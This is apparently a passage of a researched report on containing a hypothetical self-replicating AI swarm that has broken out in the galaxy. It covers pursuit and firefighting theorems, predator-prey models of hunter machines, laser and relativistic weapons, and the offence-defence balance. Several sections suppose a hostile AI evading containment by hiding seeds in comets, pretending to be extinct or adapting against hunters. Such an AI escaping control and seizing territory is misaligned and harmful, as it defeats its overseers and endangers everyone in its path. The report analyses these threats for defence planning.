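More recent work still requires the pursuers to surround the fugitive at the start. *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (2026) makes this assumption, which it calls standard, and looks for ways to catch a fugitive when the pursuers know its top speed but not its actual speed or direction. *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader* (2020) reports that earlier guarantees of catching a faster fugitive needed the pursuers to be at even angles around it. The spacing matters because a pursuer half as fast as the fugitive can cut off only the directions within 30 degrees of its own position, and one a tenth as fast only those within about 6 degrees.

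A swarm is harder to contain than a fugitive because it leaves in every direction at once, and the garrisons learn of it late. Suppose again that the interceptors are as fast as the front. Along a path that leaves the breakout at an angle θ from the direction of a garrison, its interceptors can get in front of the swarm only at distances of at least

$$r = \frac{L\,(1 - u^2/c^2)}{2\,(\cos\theta - u/c)}.$$

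When cos θ is no larger than *u*/*c*, they never get in front of it. Each garrison can therefore block only a cone of directions around its own, with a half-angle of 84 degrees at 0.1c, 60 degrees at 0.5c and 26 degrees at 0.9c. To cover the whole sky around the breakout, the defenders need more than 2/(1 − *u*/*c*) garrisons, which is more than 4 at 0.5c, 20 at 0.9c and 200 at 0.99c. The actual numbers are somewhat higher because the cones overlap.

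A few extra garrisons make a swarm much easier to surround. Six garrisons, spread evenly around the breakout and each 100 ly from it, can enclose a swarm moving at 0.1c by the time it has travelled 104 ly. If the swarm moves at 0.5c, the same six cannot close the widest gaps between them until it has travelled 485 ly. Twelve garrisons at the same distance can close the gaps by the time it has travelled 127 ly.

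The interceptors also have to hold enough stars to form a barrier without gaps. If the swarm's probes can fly no further than 10 ly before they stop to copy themselves, the barrier must be at least 10 ly deep. Around a swarm with a radius of 75 ly, a layer of that depth contains about 3,200 stars. If the probes can fly 100 ly, the layer must be at least 100 ly deep and contains about 83,000. A swarm that can launch directly at stars thousands of light-years away could cross any such barrier without stopping, and the defenders would have to stop its probes in flight or at their targets. Since coasting probes are nearly invisible, a barrier is a defence only against swarms that spread by fairly short hops.

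### Walls around a fire

Mathematicians have studied a similar problem for forest fires. In 2007 Alberto Bressan imagined a fire that spreads over a flat plain at the same speed in all directions while firefighters build a wall to contain it. The fire cannot cross the wall but can go around its ends. Bressan proved that the firefighters can contain the fire if they build more than twice as fast as it spreads, and that they always fail if they build no faster than it spreads. He conjectured that the exact threshold is twice the fire's speed.

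The lower limit did not change until 2026. *A Lower Bound on The Blob* (Schmidt, 2026) proved that speeds up to 1.5 fail, and *On the Minimum Speed for a Fire Blocking Problem* (Bressan and Talamini, 2026) soon raised this limit to about 1.626. Nobody knows whether speeds between 1.626 and 2 are enough.

| Problem | Wall speed that is enough | Wall speed that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open plain, any walls | Above 2 | 1.626 or less |
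| Open plain, one closed loop with no extra walls | Above 2 | 2 or less |
| Open plain, one spiral | Above 2.614 | 2.614 or less |
| Fire confined to half of the plain by a natural barrier | Above 1 | 1 or less |
| Endless straight wall with extra walls to delay the fire | 1.877 | 1.66 or less |

Schmidt describes a strategy that works above speed 2. Two crews start from the same point at the edge of the fire and build in opposite directions, each with half the total speed. Each crew has to move outwards as fast as the fire, and uses its remaining speed to move sideways around it. The two walls curve into spirals that meet on the far side. With a total wall speed of 3, the fire grows to about 17 times the radius it had when building began, compared with 66 times at 2.5 and about 18,000 times at 2.1. Schmidt also gives a better version that begins with a straight wall, but a speed just above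 2 would be of little use to anyone living nearby.

A single loop needs a speed above 2, meaning that the firefighters must build more than twice as fast as the fire spreads. Suppose the finished wall has length *ℓ*. Any two points on it are at most *ℓ*/2 apart along the wall, and a fire inside the loop can reach any part of the wall by a path no longer than that. The firefighters therefore have to build a length *ℓ* in less time than the fire takes to travel *ℓ*/2.

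This reasoning does not cover plans that include other walls. Firefighters might build some walls only to delay the fire and let it surround them later. For any such plan, Bressan and Talamini start from the fact that a burned area *A* has a boundary at least as long as that of a circle of the same area. After a time *t*, the walls cover at most λ*t* of the boundary, where λ is the wall speed. The fire spreads across the rest, so

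$$\frac{dA}{dt} \ge 2\sqrt{\pi A} - \lambda t.$$

If λ is at most π/2 (about 1.571), the burned area grows without limit. Bressan and Talamini raise this bound to 1.626 by comparing the fire at two different times, since firefighters cannot move a wall they have already built to where they need it later.

A garrison commander might also have to decide whether to build delaying walls of this kind, sacrificing some outposts to slow the swarm. *Geometric Firefighting in the Half-plane* (2019) studies an endless straight wall that has to keep a fire on one side. Without delaying walls, the firefighters need a speed of 2. With them, 1.877 is enough, which is a small gain. The threshold is higher if the firefighters build only a single spiral wall. Bianchini and Zizza (2025) show in *Existence of Spiral Strategies for Blocking Fire Spreading* that a speed of 2.614 or less then fails, though their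 proof relies partly on numerical calculation.

### The third dimension

The firefighter problem, which Bert Hartnell introduced in 1995, replaces the plain with a grid of points, which looks more like a map of stars. On each turn, the firefighters protect a certain number of points, and the fire then spreads to every unprotected neighbour of a burning point. On a flat square grid, one firefighter per turn is too few to contain the fire, but two can contain any fire, however large it is when they start. If the fire starts at a single point, two can stop it in eight turns, after it has burned 18 points. Feldheim and Hod (2010), in *3/2 firefighters are not enough*, proved that the exact threshold is an average of one and a half per turn. If the fire can also spread diagonally, the threshold doubles to three.

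A third dimension changes the problem much more. Develin and Hartke (2004), in *Fire Containment in Grids of Dimension Three and Higher*, proved that even a fire from a single point needs five firefighters a turn, nearly enough to cover all six of the point's neighbours. A front of *x* burning points gains roughly √*x* more each turn, so a big enough fire outgrows any fixed number of firefighters. Feldheim and Hod cite a precise version of this result, in which some fire that starts with *m*² burning points will escape *m* firefighters a turn, so a thousand firefighters a turn can fail against a fire that has already taken a million points.

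To contain every fire on a three-dimensional grid, the number of firefighters has to rise steadily from turn to turn. Dyer, Martínez-Pedroza and Thorne (2015), in *The Coarse Geometry of Hartnell's Firefighter Problem on Infinite Graphs*, proved that in *d* dimensions it is enough for the number on turn *n* to grow in proportion to

$$n^{d-2},$$

and that a lower power of *n* is too little. This matches the geometry. After *n* turns the edge of the fire has about *n*^(*d*−1) points, and the firefighters have had *n* turns in which to cover it. Dyer and colleagues also show that the same growth rate is enough if the fire can jump over protected points, provided that its jumps have a fixed maximum length. Long hops make containment more expensive, but they do not change how the cost grows.

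### From fires to galaxies

These theorems apply to a galaxy only by analogy, because nobody has proved a similar result for armed machines. They suggest that for roughly the first 500 ly, while the swarm expands in three dimensions, the defenders would have to secure a growing number of stars each year. After that, the swarm fills the thickness of the disc and spreads mostly in two dimensions, so securing a constant number of stars each year could in principle be enough.

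That rate would still be high. For a swarm with 10 ly hops, each light-year of wall through the full thickness of the disc contains about 40 stars. Against a front moving at 0.5c, Bressan's threshold of 2 corresponds to building one light-year of wall, and so securing 40 more stars, every year. If the defenders began when the swarm had a radius of 500 ly and secured 60 stars a year, the two ends of their wall would meet only after the swarm had reached about 8,300 ly. If garrisons had met the swarm at 7.5 ly, the whole barrier around it would contain about 80 stars. Against a front moving at 0.017c, securing slightly more than one star a year would be enough even in the disc. The edge of the Galaxy could also help, since Bressan's threshold falls from 2 to 1 when a straight natural barrier blocks one side.

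Several of the assumptions favour the defenders. Firefighters in these models know where the fire is, can protect any point they choose, and never lose a point they have protected. Real defenders would have old information and would need time to travel. *Firefighting with a Distance-Based Restriction* (2022) limits how far each firefighter can move between turns. On the flat square grid, two firefighters are still enough if each can move three steps a turn, but if each can move only one, it takes four, which is enough to surround a single burning point immediately. A swarm, unlike a fire, could also concentrate its attack on the weakest garrison. Another assumption favours the swarm, because firefighters can never put out a burning point, whereas real defenders might retake a star.

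Even a complete barrier has to last, because in Wiley's colonisation model the death of a single colony on the edge can let a trapped civilisation start spreading again. If each of the 3,200 garrisons around a 75 ly swarm had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any year, one would fail about every 300 years on average. The defenders would therefore have to clear the stars inside the barrier as well as guard it.

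## Could self-replicating hunters keep the swarm down?

Clearing every star inside a barrier might take more ships than any shipyard could build. Defenders could instead release hunters, self-replicating machines that destroy the swarm's machines. Hunters released behind the front probably could not catch up with it, as Wiley argues, so they would have to work at stars that the swarm has already taken or is about to reach. How much of the swarm survives there depends mainly on what the hunters consume.

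The idea of probes that prey on other probes began as a possible explanation for why we have found no sign of other civilisations. In one paragraph of a long review in *Astrobiology*, Chyba and Hand (2005) objected that predictions of rapid colonisation rely on exponential growth and neglect ecology. Predation among probes is plausible, since a probe consists of refined metal and finished parts and might be easier to use than an asteroid. Chyba and Hand credited the point about predation to the biologist Stephen Palumbi. They claimed only that predation would slow the probes' spread, not that it would wipe them out, and admitted that it was hard to choose the numbers for such a model with any confidence.

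### The equations

Ecologists describe predators and prey with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. For a single star, let *R* be the number of the swarm's machines and *P* the number of hunters. Then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = b_R R\left(1 - \frac{R}{K}\right) - d_R R P, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = b_P R P - d_P P.$$

The first term on the left is the swarm's growth. A small swarm grows exponentially at the rate $b_R$, and growth stops when the swarm reaches the capacity *K*, the largest number of machines the star can support. The second term is the swarm's losses to hunters. Encounters between hunters and machines are proportional to both *R* and *P*, and $d_R$ measures how often an encounter ends with a hunter destroying a machine.

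In the hunters' equation, $b_P$ measures how many new hunters each encounter yields, since the hunters build their copies only from their victims. The last term is the hunters' losses, at the rate $d_P$, so without prey they die out.

The two populations tend to rise and fall in turn. Plentiful prey lets the hunters multiply until they have eaten most of it, the hunters then starve, and the prey recovers. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives the length of a cycle as

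$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\tau_{\text{prey}}\,\tau_{\text{pred}}},$$

where the two times describe how quickly the prey grows and how quickly the predators die off.

### Five hundred stars

Forgan applied these equations to predatory probes in his 2019 study. He placed 500 stars in the Galaxy's habitable zone, the ring around the centre where astronomers think life has the best chance. He connected them in a minimal spanning tree, a network that joins all the stars by the shortest possible set of links, without loops. At each star, both populations grow and shrink as in the equations, and some machines of each kind move along the links to neighbouring stars. In units of a thousand probes, each star has a capacity of 20, the ratio $d_P/b_P$ is 1, and $b_R/d_R$ is about 0.45.

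The populations oscillated with a period of about nine million years, and the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle. Prey survived in large numbers, so Forgan rejected predation as an explanation of why nobody has seen a probe.

His network is a coarse model of the Galaxy. Ellery estimates that the habitable zone contains about 12 billion stars, so each star in the model represents about 24 million real ones. The network is also a tree, with only one route between any two stars, whereas a real swarm could go around an obstacle.

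The timescale is also long. By Ellery's formula, a nine-million-year cycle means that the growth and starvation times average about 1.4 million years. If both equal that average, the swings at a single star shrink to about 3% of their original size in 200 million years, which fits Forgan's settling phase. A swarm that doubled every year, facing hunters that starved equally quickly, would complete a cycle in about nine years. The final populations at each star would be the same as in the slower case, because they depend only on the capacity and the ratios between the rates.

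### Why some of the swarm survives

At a single star, the hunters' numbers stop changing when their births balance their losses. That happens at $R = d_P/b_P = 1$, or 1,000 of the swarm's machines. Without hunters there would be 20,000, so the hunters reduce the swarm by 95% but never end it. Balancing the swarm's growth against its losses then gives the number of hunters:

$$P = \frac{b_R}{d_R}\left(1 - \frac{R}{K}\right) \approx 0.43,$$

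or about 430.

Deadlier weapons would not reduce the number of survivors, since $d_R$ does not affect it. If each hunter killed twice as often but produced no more offspring, half as many hunters would live off the same 1,000 machines. A swarm that copied itself faster would feed more hunters but have no more survivors. The hunters would leave fewer survivors only if they reproduced more when prey was scarce or lasted longer without it.

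A 95% reduction would do little to stop the swarm from spreading if its replicators are light. With 5% of a Dyson swarm's power, launching a 30-gram replicator at 0.5c towards every star in the Milky Way would take six hours instead of 18 minutes. Suppression would help more against 500-tonne replicators, whose launches would take 12,000 years instead of 600.

The equations also allow fractions of a machine, which makes the swarm look harder to destroy at any one star than it would be. Suppose a few hunters arrive at a star that the swarm has filled, and the growth and starvation times are equal. The hunters multiply to about 7,600, and the swarm falls to roughly a thousandth of one machine before it recovers. Ecologists call this the attofox problem ("atto-" means a billionth of a billionth). Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*,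 note that a real population could have gone extinct at such a low level.

Real hunters might therefore clear a star at their first attempt, but then they would starve, because they depend on the swarm for food. If their numbers halved every year, the starvation rate that corresponds to yearly doubling, all 7,600 would be gone in about 13 years. A seed that stayed dormant for longer than that, or arrived later from another star, would meet no hunters.

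### Predators that can also mine

Chen and colleagues object that Forgan's predators can live only on other probes. A probe that mutated into a predator would still have the mining equipment it inherited. Its main purpose is to replicate, and a mutation would be unlikely to make it live exclusively on other probes. They therefore add two terms to the equations. One lets the predators grow on ordinary resources, and the other converts prey into predators at a small, steady rate to represent further mutations.

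With these additions, the original probes go extinct, and the predators replace them and multiply exponentially, or up to some capacity if resources are limited. Setting the mutation rate to zero after the first predators appear doesn't change this, so the extra food is responsible. In the example that Chen and colleagues plot, prey alone would grow at a net rate of 0.99 and predators without prey at 0.75. The prey still die out, because nothing limits the predators' numbers and they eventually kill prey faster than the prey can breed.

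Ellery writes that predator-prey models produce oscillation rather than extinction of self-replicators. For the original line of probes, that is true only if the predators need prey to survive. In the model with mining, the original line dies out and only predators survive. Chen and colleagues expect this to recur as mutations produce new predators, so they agree with Forgan that predation cannot explain the empty sky.

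Chen and colleagues advise designers of exploratory probes not to make a probe stop gathering material when it no longer recognises its own kind. If the two functions were linked, a mutation could produce predators that feed only on the original probes, and growth would stall. A cautious defender might want this kind of predator, because it could not outlive the swarm. But it could not eliminate the swarm either, and making it short-lived for extra safety would make matters worse. In one of the paper's examples, predators with no other food and a very high death rate leave about 47,600 units of prey, with only two units of predators living off them.

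### Hunters that do not starve

Neither Forgan nor Chen and colleagues consider hunters built on purpose. The new calculation below uses Forgan's equation for the swarm but changes one assumption about the hunters. They now build their copies from asteroids and maintain a fixed number at each star, whether or not any prey remains.

The swarm then shrinks at any size if its losses per machine exceed its fastest growth, which happens when

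$$P > \frac{b_R}{d_R} \approx 0.45.$$

With Forgan's values, this means 450 hunters at each star. The table shows what the same equation gives for a swarm that would double every year if left alone.

| Hunters kept at the star | Machines the swarm can sustain | Time to cut a full swarm to one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | Never |
| 225 | 10,000 | Never |
| 428 | About 1,000 | Never |
| 495 | None | About 110 years |
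| 900 | None | 13 years |
| 4,500 | None | 19 months |

Hunters that live off the swarm settle at almost the same number, about 430, and leave 1,000 machines alive. Slightly more hunters would be enough to wipe out the swarm, but their numbers fall as soon as the machines become scarce. Independently fed hunters keep destroying machines until none are left, and are still there if another one arrives.

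Nobody knows how often a hunter would win a fight, so the figure of 450 has no practical meaning. The more informative result is that the threshold rises in proportion to the swarm's growth rate, so a swarm that copies itself ten times as fast requires ten times as many hunters. The number of hunters also has to exceed the threshold at every star. One neglected system could keep sending probes to the others, and hunters in those systems would destroy the new arrivals but could never stand down.

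Stationing 450 hunters at each of 100 billion stars would take 45 trillion hunters. Eradicating the swarm this way would leave a second population of self-replicators, whose numbers the prey no longer limited. Only the supply of raw material or a built-in restriction would stop them from multiplying further, and they might also turn on their makers. Ellery suggests limiting the number of generations, much as most human cells can divide only so many times. Starting from one machine, 46 doublings would produce enough hunters for the whole Galaxy. But hunters wear out, and a line that had used up its generations could not replace them, so its star would eventually be left unguarded.

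### What the equations leave out

In the equations, each hunter destroys the same fraction of the swarm per year, however large the swarm is. A real hunter can fight only so many machines at once. Suppose each enemy machine is half as likely to be destroyed when there are 1,000 at the star as when there are only a few, and even less likely when there are more. Then 900 hunters can destroy any swarm of fewer than about 1,100 machines, but a larger one outgrows them and levels off at nearly 18,000. Destroying a swarm of any size would take about 2,500 hunters. Stopping a swarm therefore takes far fewer hunters if they are already at the star when the first seed lands than if they are sent to retake it.

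Hiding causes a different problem. Using the same constant fraction means assuming that the last machine is as easy to find as the first, which is reasonable only while the machines are active. If no hunter could tell a dormant seed from a rock, adding hunters would help little. They would have to wait for the seed to wake up, and independently fed hunters could wait for thousands of years if they kept copying themselves accurately.

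The most serious omission is intelligence. Mutated predators and prey follow fixed rules until chance changes them. Chyba and Hand already thought it dangerous to assume that evolving machines would keep behaving as their designers wanted. An intelligent swarm could change its behaviour without waiting for mutations. It could study captured hunters, concentrate its forces against a few hundred of them, or pretend to be extinct. In the equations, it would be choosing its own value of $d_R$. If it learned to win nine out of ten fights that it used to lose, the threshold would rise from 450 hunters to 4,500, and the hunters that had held the star for centuries would be too few. Chen and colleagues mention probes that evade or fight their rivals, and rivals that make contact and cooperate, but their model includes none of this.

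Intelligent hunters could also adapt, by sharing what they learned, searching systematically and building up reserves before they attacked, so it is hard to say which side the omission favours. Ellery argues that predator and prey probes would need to copy themselves accurately to avoid an evolutionary arms race. Accurate copying would stop the hunters from evolving, but the swarm could still redesign itself deliberately. To keep up, defenders would have to send the hunters new designs, at the speed of light or slower, or let the hunters redesign themselves.

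## What force would it take to clear a star system or to hold one?

Clearing a star system and holding one both require weapons that can destroy the swarm's machines, and physics limits the choice. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, describes three kinds that work over cosmic distances: beams of light, relativistic projectiles, and invasion craft that brake at the target and fight there. Either side could build all of them. A containment force would defend its own systems but would have to attack wherever the swarm had already settled, so it matters a great deal whether these weapons favour attack or defence.

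### Beams

A laser beam spreads as it travels. If it leaves a mirror or array of diameter *D*, then at a distance *L* it lights up a spot of radius

$$r = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda L}{D},$$

where λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of one micrometre, an array 1,000 km wide produces a spot about 1,150 km in radius from 100 ly away, small enough to fall entirely on an Earth-sized planet. Breaking up the Earth takes about 2.5 × 10³² J, which is the Sun's whole output for about a week. Stross's beam, which is supposed to destroy such a planet in under an hour, could not do this with the power of one Sun-like star. In about ten seconds, though, it could deliver the energy needed to boil away all the oceans, which would be quite enough for anyone living there.

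Millidge imagines a whole galaxy's lasers converging on one planet. He estimates their power at 10³⁵ W and the energy needed to break up the Earth at 10³² J, which imply that the planet would vaporise in a millisecond. He mistakenly gives the time as ten microseconds, and Wiblin, retelling the example, says "a few microseconds". The error does not affect the argument, since nobody could react in a millisecond either.

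Millidge makes a more serious mistake about aim, thinking that arrays thousands of kilometres across could hit targets a few hundred kilometres wide in a neighbouring galaxy. At the distance of Andromeda, the beam from a 1,000 km array would be 29 million km in radius, and narrowing that radius to 100 km would take an array about 2 AU wide (1 AU is the distance between the Earth and the Sun). An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out the mistake but puts the required width at 100 to 1,000 AU, whereas the formula it quotes gives less than 1 AU for a spot 300 km in radius. A civilisation that can enclose stars could presumably spread mirrors over 2 AU, so the weapon remains possible, though much harder to build than Millidge suggests.

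Lasers all over a galaxy could follow a timetable drawn up tens of thousands of years earlier, so that their light arrived together, even if they could not coordinate during a battle, which is another of the critique's objections.

### Burning without aiming

Even a wide beam could destroy a Dyson swarm. The collectors are thin, and light with an intensity of a megawatt per square metre would heat them to about 1,700 K, close to the melting point of steel. The Sun's whole output could supply that intensity over a circle 11 million km in radius. A mirror about 100 metres wide can produce a spot of that size from 100 light-years away. An attacker with its own Dyson swarm could therefore use a vast number of modest lasers instead of combining them into one giant array.

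At this intensity, a collector weighing 400 grams per square metre melts in about a second. Vaporising rock to a depth of one metre takes much more energy, roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ J per square metre of surface. The table shows how long the Sun's whole output would take to sweep a circle around the target star once, hitting everything in it.

| Radius of the circle | Time to melt thin collectors | Time to vaporise a metre of rock |
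|---|---|---|
| 1 AU (the Earth's distance from the Sun) | 3 minutes | 2 months |
| 5 AU (roughly Jupiter's distance) | 1.3 hours | 4 years |
| 50 AU (beyond Pluto's average distance) | 5 days | 440 years |
| 1 ly (most of the Sun's cloud of distant comets) | 23,000 years | 700 million years |

Real lasers would waste much of the power, which might stretch the three minutes to twenty. Even so, one Dyson swarm could wreck another from 100 light-years away, and the target would get no warning, because no signal could reach it before the beams did. Machines under a few metres of rock would survive far longer, and those among the distant comets would be almost out of reach.

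This calculation weakens one of the best-known arguments for defence. Lukas Finnveden reasons that an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small area, so the defender can escape by moving unpredictably. This works against a narrow beam. An attacker 100 ly away sees the target as it was a century ago, and the beam takes another century to arrive. If an object at the Earth's distance from the Sun changed its speed by 1 metre per second at the start of those 200 years, it could drift 19 million km from its expected place. But a sweep of the whole inner system would hit the object wherever it had gone. Dodging therefore helps only if the object is also well shielded or far from the star, and a solar collector cannot be either.

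Dodging works much better over intergalactic distances. Over 5 million years, a habitat that changed its speed by 1 km per second could be up to about 17 ly from where the attacker expected it. Millidge therefore recommends that a galaxy's inhabitants live in billions of wandering habitats, fuelled with hydrogen taken from stars, and treat anything they keep in fixed orbits as expendable. The critique objects that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. That is true of the total, but an attacker needs each habitat's location, which can't be determined from a faint glow across a whole region.

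### Relativistic projectiles

A projectile needs no explosive, because its kinetic energy is

$$E = \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}} - 1\right)mc^2.$$

At 0.9c, a one-kilogram projectile carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT. Unlike a beam, a projectile can carry sensors and small thrusters to look for its target on the way and correct its course, so it could still hit a target that had moved since the launch.

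The defenders can stop the projectile without destroying it, either by pushing it off course by more than it can correct or by blinding its sensors. The critique allows them 4,000 seconds to deflect a projectile that they first see one light-hour (about 7 AU) away, because that is how long it takes to fly that distance at 0.9c. But the light takes an hour to reach the defenders, and by then the projectile has covered nine-tenths of the distance. It hits them less than seven minutes later. A laser fired as soon as they see the projectile reaches it only 210 seconds before impact.

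| Speed | Energy of one kilogram | Time from first sight at one light-hour to impact | Sideways speed needed for a miss of 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.11 megatons | 9 hours | 3.4 m/s |
| 0.5c | 3.3 megatons | 1 hour | 42 m/s |
| 0.9c | 28 megatons | 6.7 minutes | 475 m/s |
| 0.99c | 131 megatons | 36 seconds | 5,500 m/s |

Deflecting the projectile still takes far less energy than launching it. Using only the pressure of light, a very inefficient method, the defenders would need roughly 3 × 10²⁰ J to push a million-tonne projectile sideways at 475 m/s. The attacker would have used about 350,000 times as much energy to accelerate it to 0.9c. The defenders would need much less energy if their lasers boiled material off one side of the projectile, because the escaping vapour would push it. The lasers have to be well away from the projectile's target, because light from straight ahead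 would only slow the projectile down.

Millidge's case for defence relies mainly on this imbalance, and Wiblin's summary relies on it too. But the imbalance is in energy, and the defenders may run out of time first. Millidge thinks the lasers around one star might deal with hundreds or thousands of projectiles per second. At 1,000 per second, they could deflect about 210,000 in 210 seconds. An attacker could send a million one-kilogram projectiles, each with the energy of a very large nuclear bomb, using a total of 1.2 × 10²³ J, which the Sun produces in a third of a millisecond.

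Small projectiles are also hard to see. By Hoang and Loeb's formula, a one-kilogram projectile with a frontal area of 10 square centimetres would emit only a few tens of watts as it flew through interstellar gas at 0.9c. The formula is not exact at that speed, but the projectile would still be much too faint for the defenders to count on spotting it a light-hour away. Millidge admits that the defender would probably win the contest over detection.

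In a 2026 follow-up to the post on galactic dangers, JordanStone suggests surrounding star systems with fields of debris to destroy anything that arrives near the speed of light. This could work surprisingly well, because a grain weighing a millionth of a gram would hit a projectile at 0.9c with the energy of 28 kg of TNT. The defenders would need about as much material as there is in an asteroid 100 km across to give each one-kilogram projectile a 99% chance of hitting at least one grain as it crossed a shell at 1 AU. The projectile's fragments would keep going at nearly the same speed, but they would spread over thousands of kilometres before they reached anything close to the star, so few would hit a habitat.

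JordanStone proposes the debris field as a defence against self-replicating spacecraft. It would stop a bombardment but not these spacecraft, because they have to slow down before they can settle. At 10 km per second, the same grain delivers a twentieth of a joule, which is harmless.

### Craft that land

Invasion craft are the weakest weapon in Millidge's account. They must carry the means to brake, so launching them takes more energy, and a modest laser could ruin their delicate machinery. On arrival they face an enemy with factories all around. In a war between galaxies, the attacker's supplies would take millions of years to arrive, while the defender's might take decades or centuries.

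But a swarm spreads by landing, and it needs to land only once at each star. In Millidge's war scenario, the attacker would bombard the defending galaxy for millions of years and then slip small probes through gaps in its sensors. The probes would use the wreckage to replicate and to build weapons that could hit neighbouring stars in hundreds or thousands of years instead of millions. Wiblin calls this the attacker's ideal.

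A garrison already in the system would have a good chance of destroying the probes if the swarm grows slowly. Suppose a 30-gram seed lands on an asteroid and doubles its machinery every year. It would take 35 years to reach a million tonnes. If the garrison inspected every rock once a decade, it would never face more than about 30 kg of machinery from any one seed. If the machinery doubled every month, it would reach a million tonnes in three years, and inspections once a decade would be useless. A 500-tonne seed that doubled every year would reach a million tonnes in only 11 years, although such a large craft would be easier to see when it braked.

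Holding a system therefore mostly requires regular inspection. The garrison needs enough lasers to stop projectiles and enough small craft to reach every body where a seed might land. It needs a fleet that can match the whole swarm only if the swarm attacks in strength.

### Clearing a system

Clearing a system that the swarm already holds is much harder, even though destroying most of its machinery is easy. If an attack destroys all but a millionth of the machines, the rest can replace the losses in about 20 doublings, because a million is about 2²⁰. With yearly doubling, that takes about 20 years. Destroying all but a billionth would delay the recovery by only about ten more years.

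A single surviving 30-gram seed could rebuild a swarm with the mass of Mercury in 83 doublings if it found enough material. To clear the system for good, the defenders would have to destroy every seed or stop every survivor from growing.

An AI that expected an attack would make clearing a system as difficult as it could, for example by hiding seeds in comets. The cloud of comets around the Sun may contain a trillion bodies more than 1 km across. Putting a 30-gram seed in each would take 30 million tonnes of material, about the mass of a rock 300 metres wide. After a few centuries under the swarm, any comet could contain a seed. Delivering the seeds would take time and power, so defenders who retook the system early would have far fewer hiding places to search.

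Searching a star system would be harder than supplying the energy to clear it. Vaporising all the rock in the asteroid belt would take about 2.4 × 10²⁸ J, roughly a minute of the Sun's output, if the defenders could deliver it to each body. But they would first have to find the bodies. A trillion comets within a light year of the star would be about 10 AU apart, or half a year's travel at 100 km per second. A billion inspection craft, each responsible for a thousand comets, would spend about 500 years travelling between them. Seeds drifting freely in space would take even longer to find.

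The search would also have to be extremely thorough. If the system contained a million seeds and each pass found 99% of those left, 10,000 would survive the first pass, 100 the second and one the third. But this assumes every pass would be equally effective. The seeds that escaped the first pass would tend to be the best hidden, so a fourth pass with the same instruments might find none of those that remained.

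In a comment on JordanStone's 2025 post, Aviel Parrack imagines a civilisation that protects itself by keeping many hidden sites in interstellar space, so that an enemy would have to search for millennia to find them. Parrack's first thought was that this would protect good societies from bad ones, but it would protect a hostile AI just as well.

After destroying the swarm's industry, the defenders would in practice have to stay and patrol the system, so that they could destroy any reactivated seed before it launched new probes. Because a dormant seed does no harm, they might reasonably call the system secure even though they could never confirm that no seeds remained.

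### Which side has the advantage?

Strategists call this question the offence-defence balance. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* explains that some settings favour the attacker and others the defender, and that new technology can reverse the advantage. Mountains favour defence, for example, while open ground favours attack. The machine gun is often said to have given defenders the advantage in the trenches of the First World War.

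Millidge's conclusion applies to two mature civilisations, each controlling its own galaxy and equally capable and cautious. The attacker would have to send matter between galaxies and act on information millions of years old, and would probably use up more resources in the war than it could gain. He doubts that even an AI obsessed with making paperclips would invade its neighbours, since the war would leave it with fewer paperclips. The argument is plausible for an AI that wants resources. Millidge and Wiblin both acknowledge that an AI that valued the destruction of others for its own sake would not be deterred by the losses.

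For a breakout inside the Milky Way, Millidge concedes that attack and defence are much more finely balanced. Beams arrive after years or centuries, projectiles are harder to detect against the background of a busy galaxy, and the defender keeps only a small advantage. The three-minute sweep suggests that even this overstates the advantage of defenders who depend on a Dyson swarm. A commenter, Sharmake, claims that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm is almost invulnerable to extinction, unless we are badly wrong about physics. This might be true of people in shielded habitats far from the star, but the swarm itself would be destroyed first.

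Anders Sandberg is more cautious in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*. Distance gives a target time to move, so spreading out makes people safer, whereas everything in Earth orbit is within easy reach of lasers, missiles and fast debris. But he doesn't expect safety to increase steadily with distance, because better ships could bring neighbouring star systems within easy reach and make war practical again, up to distances the size of a galaxy. On the largest scales he expects peace, because the expansion of space eventually carries regions too far apart for even light to cross. A breakout among neighbouring stars would fall in the range where Sandberg is least sure.

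In 2025 JordanStone argued that attack would beat defense at the limits of technology, because nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour any country that took thousands of years to build, and no shield would stop vacuum decay. The nuclear example is of limited help because cities cannot move and missiles reach them in minutes. Vacuum decay would be unstoppable if anyone could trigger it, but it would also destroy the swarm, so only an AI with no interest in surviving would use it.

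By 2026 JordanStone had changed sides on the main question, arguing in a follow-up post that fundamental physics should settle it in favour of defence, although the size of the advantage is hard to pin down. JordanStone now considers self-replicating spacecraft potentially easy to defend against, unless somebody releases them into uninhabited space and they have time to grow. This is close to Finnveden's view that monitoring would catch them in time. Both views depend on early action and barely address an AI that has already taken a thousand systems.

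### Unequal opponents

Millidge assumes that the opponents are equal. This is a sensible way to measure which side has the advantage, so the critique of Millidge goes too far when it says the assumption makes his conclusion circular. But a contest between equals is a poor forecast of a real war. A swarm that broke out a million years ago could have far more power than a young civilisation in its path, and a well-prepared galaxy could have far more power than a swarm that broke out last century.

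How much this matters depends on how many systems' combined power it takes to overcome one prepared system, a ratio that JordanStone says is hard to pin down. Suppose it takes 100, a number used only for illustration because nobody has calculated a real one. A swarm moving at 0.5c would hold about seven stars when it met a garrison 10 ly from the breakout, too few to break through. If the nearest garrison were 100 ly away, the swarm would hold about 7,000 stars and have up to 70 times the power it needed, although it could not use all of it at once.

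The defenders face the same ratio when they try to retake lost systems. To overpower seven well-prepared stars that support one another, they would need the power of 700 systems, or every system within about 35 light-years if all of them were settled and armed. To overpower 7,000, they would need 700,000, or every system within about 350 light-years. If the defensive advantage were smaller, both sides would need less force to capture systems, and the swarm's first attacks would be more dangerous.

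Defence dominance therefore protects whoever is established first, whatever their aims. Wiblin finds it reassuring that a mature civilisation would be so hard to dislodge, and predicts that each galaxy will end up belonging to whoever colonised it first. In that case, a hostile AI that colonised the Milky Way first would keep it. Parrack sees the same problem with societies that practise torture, since others might have strong reasons to intervene but be unable to.

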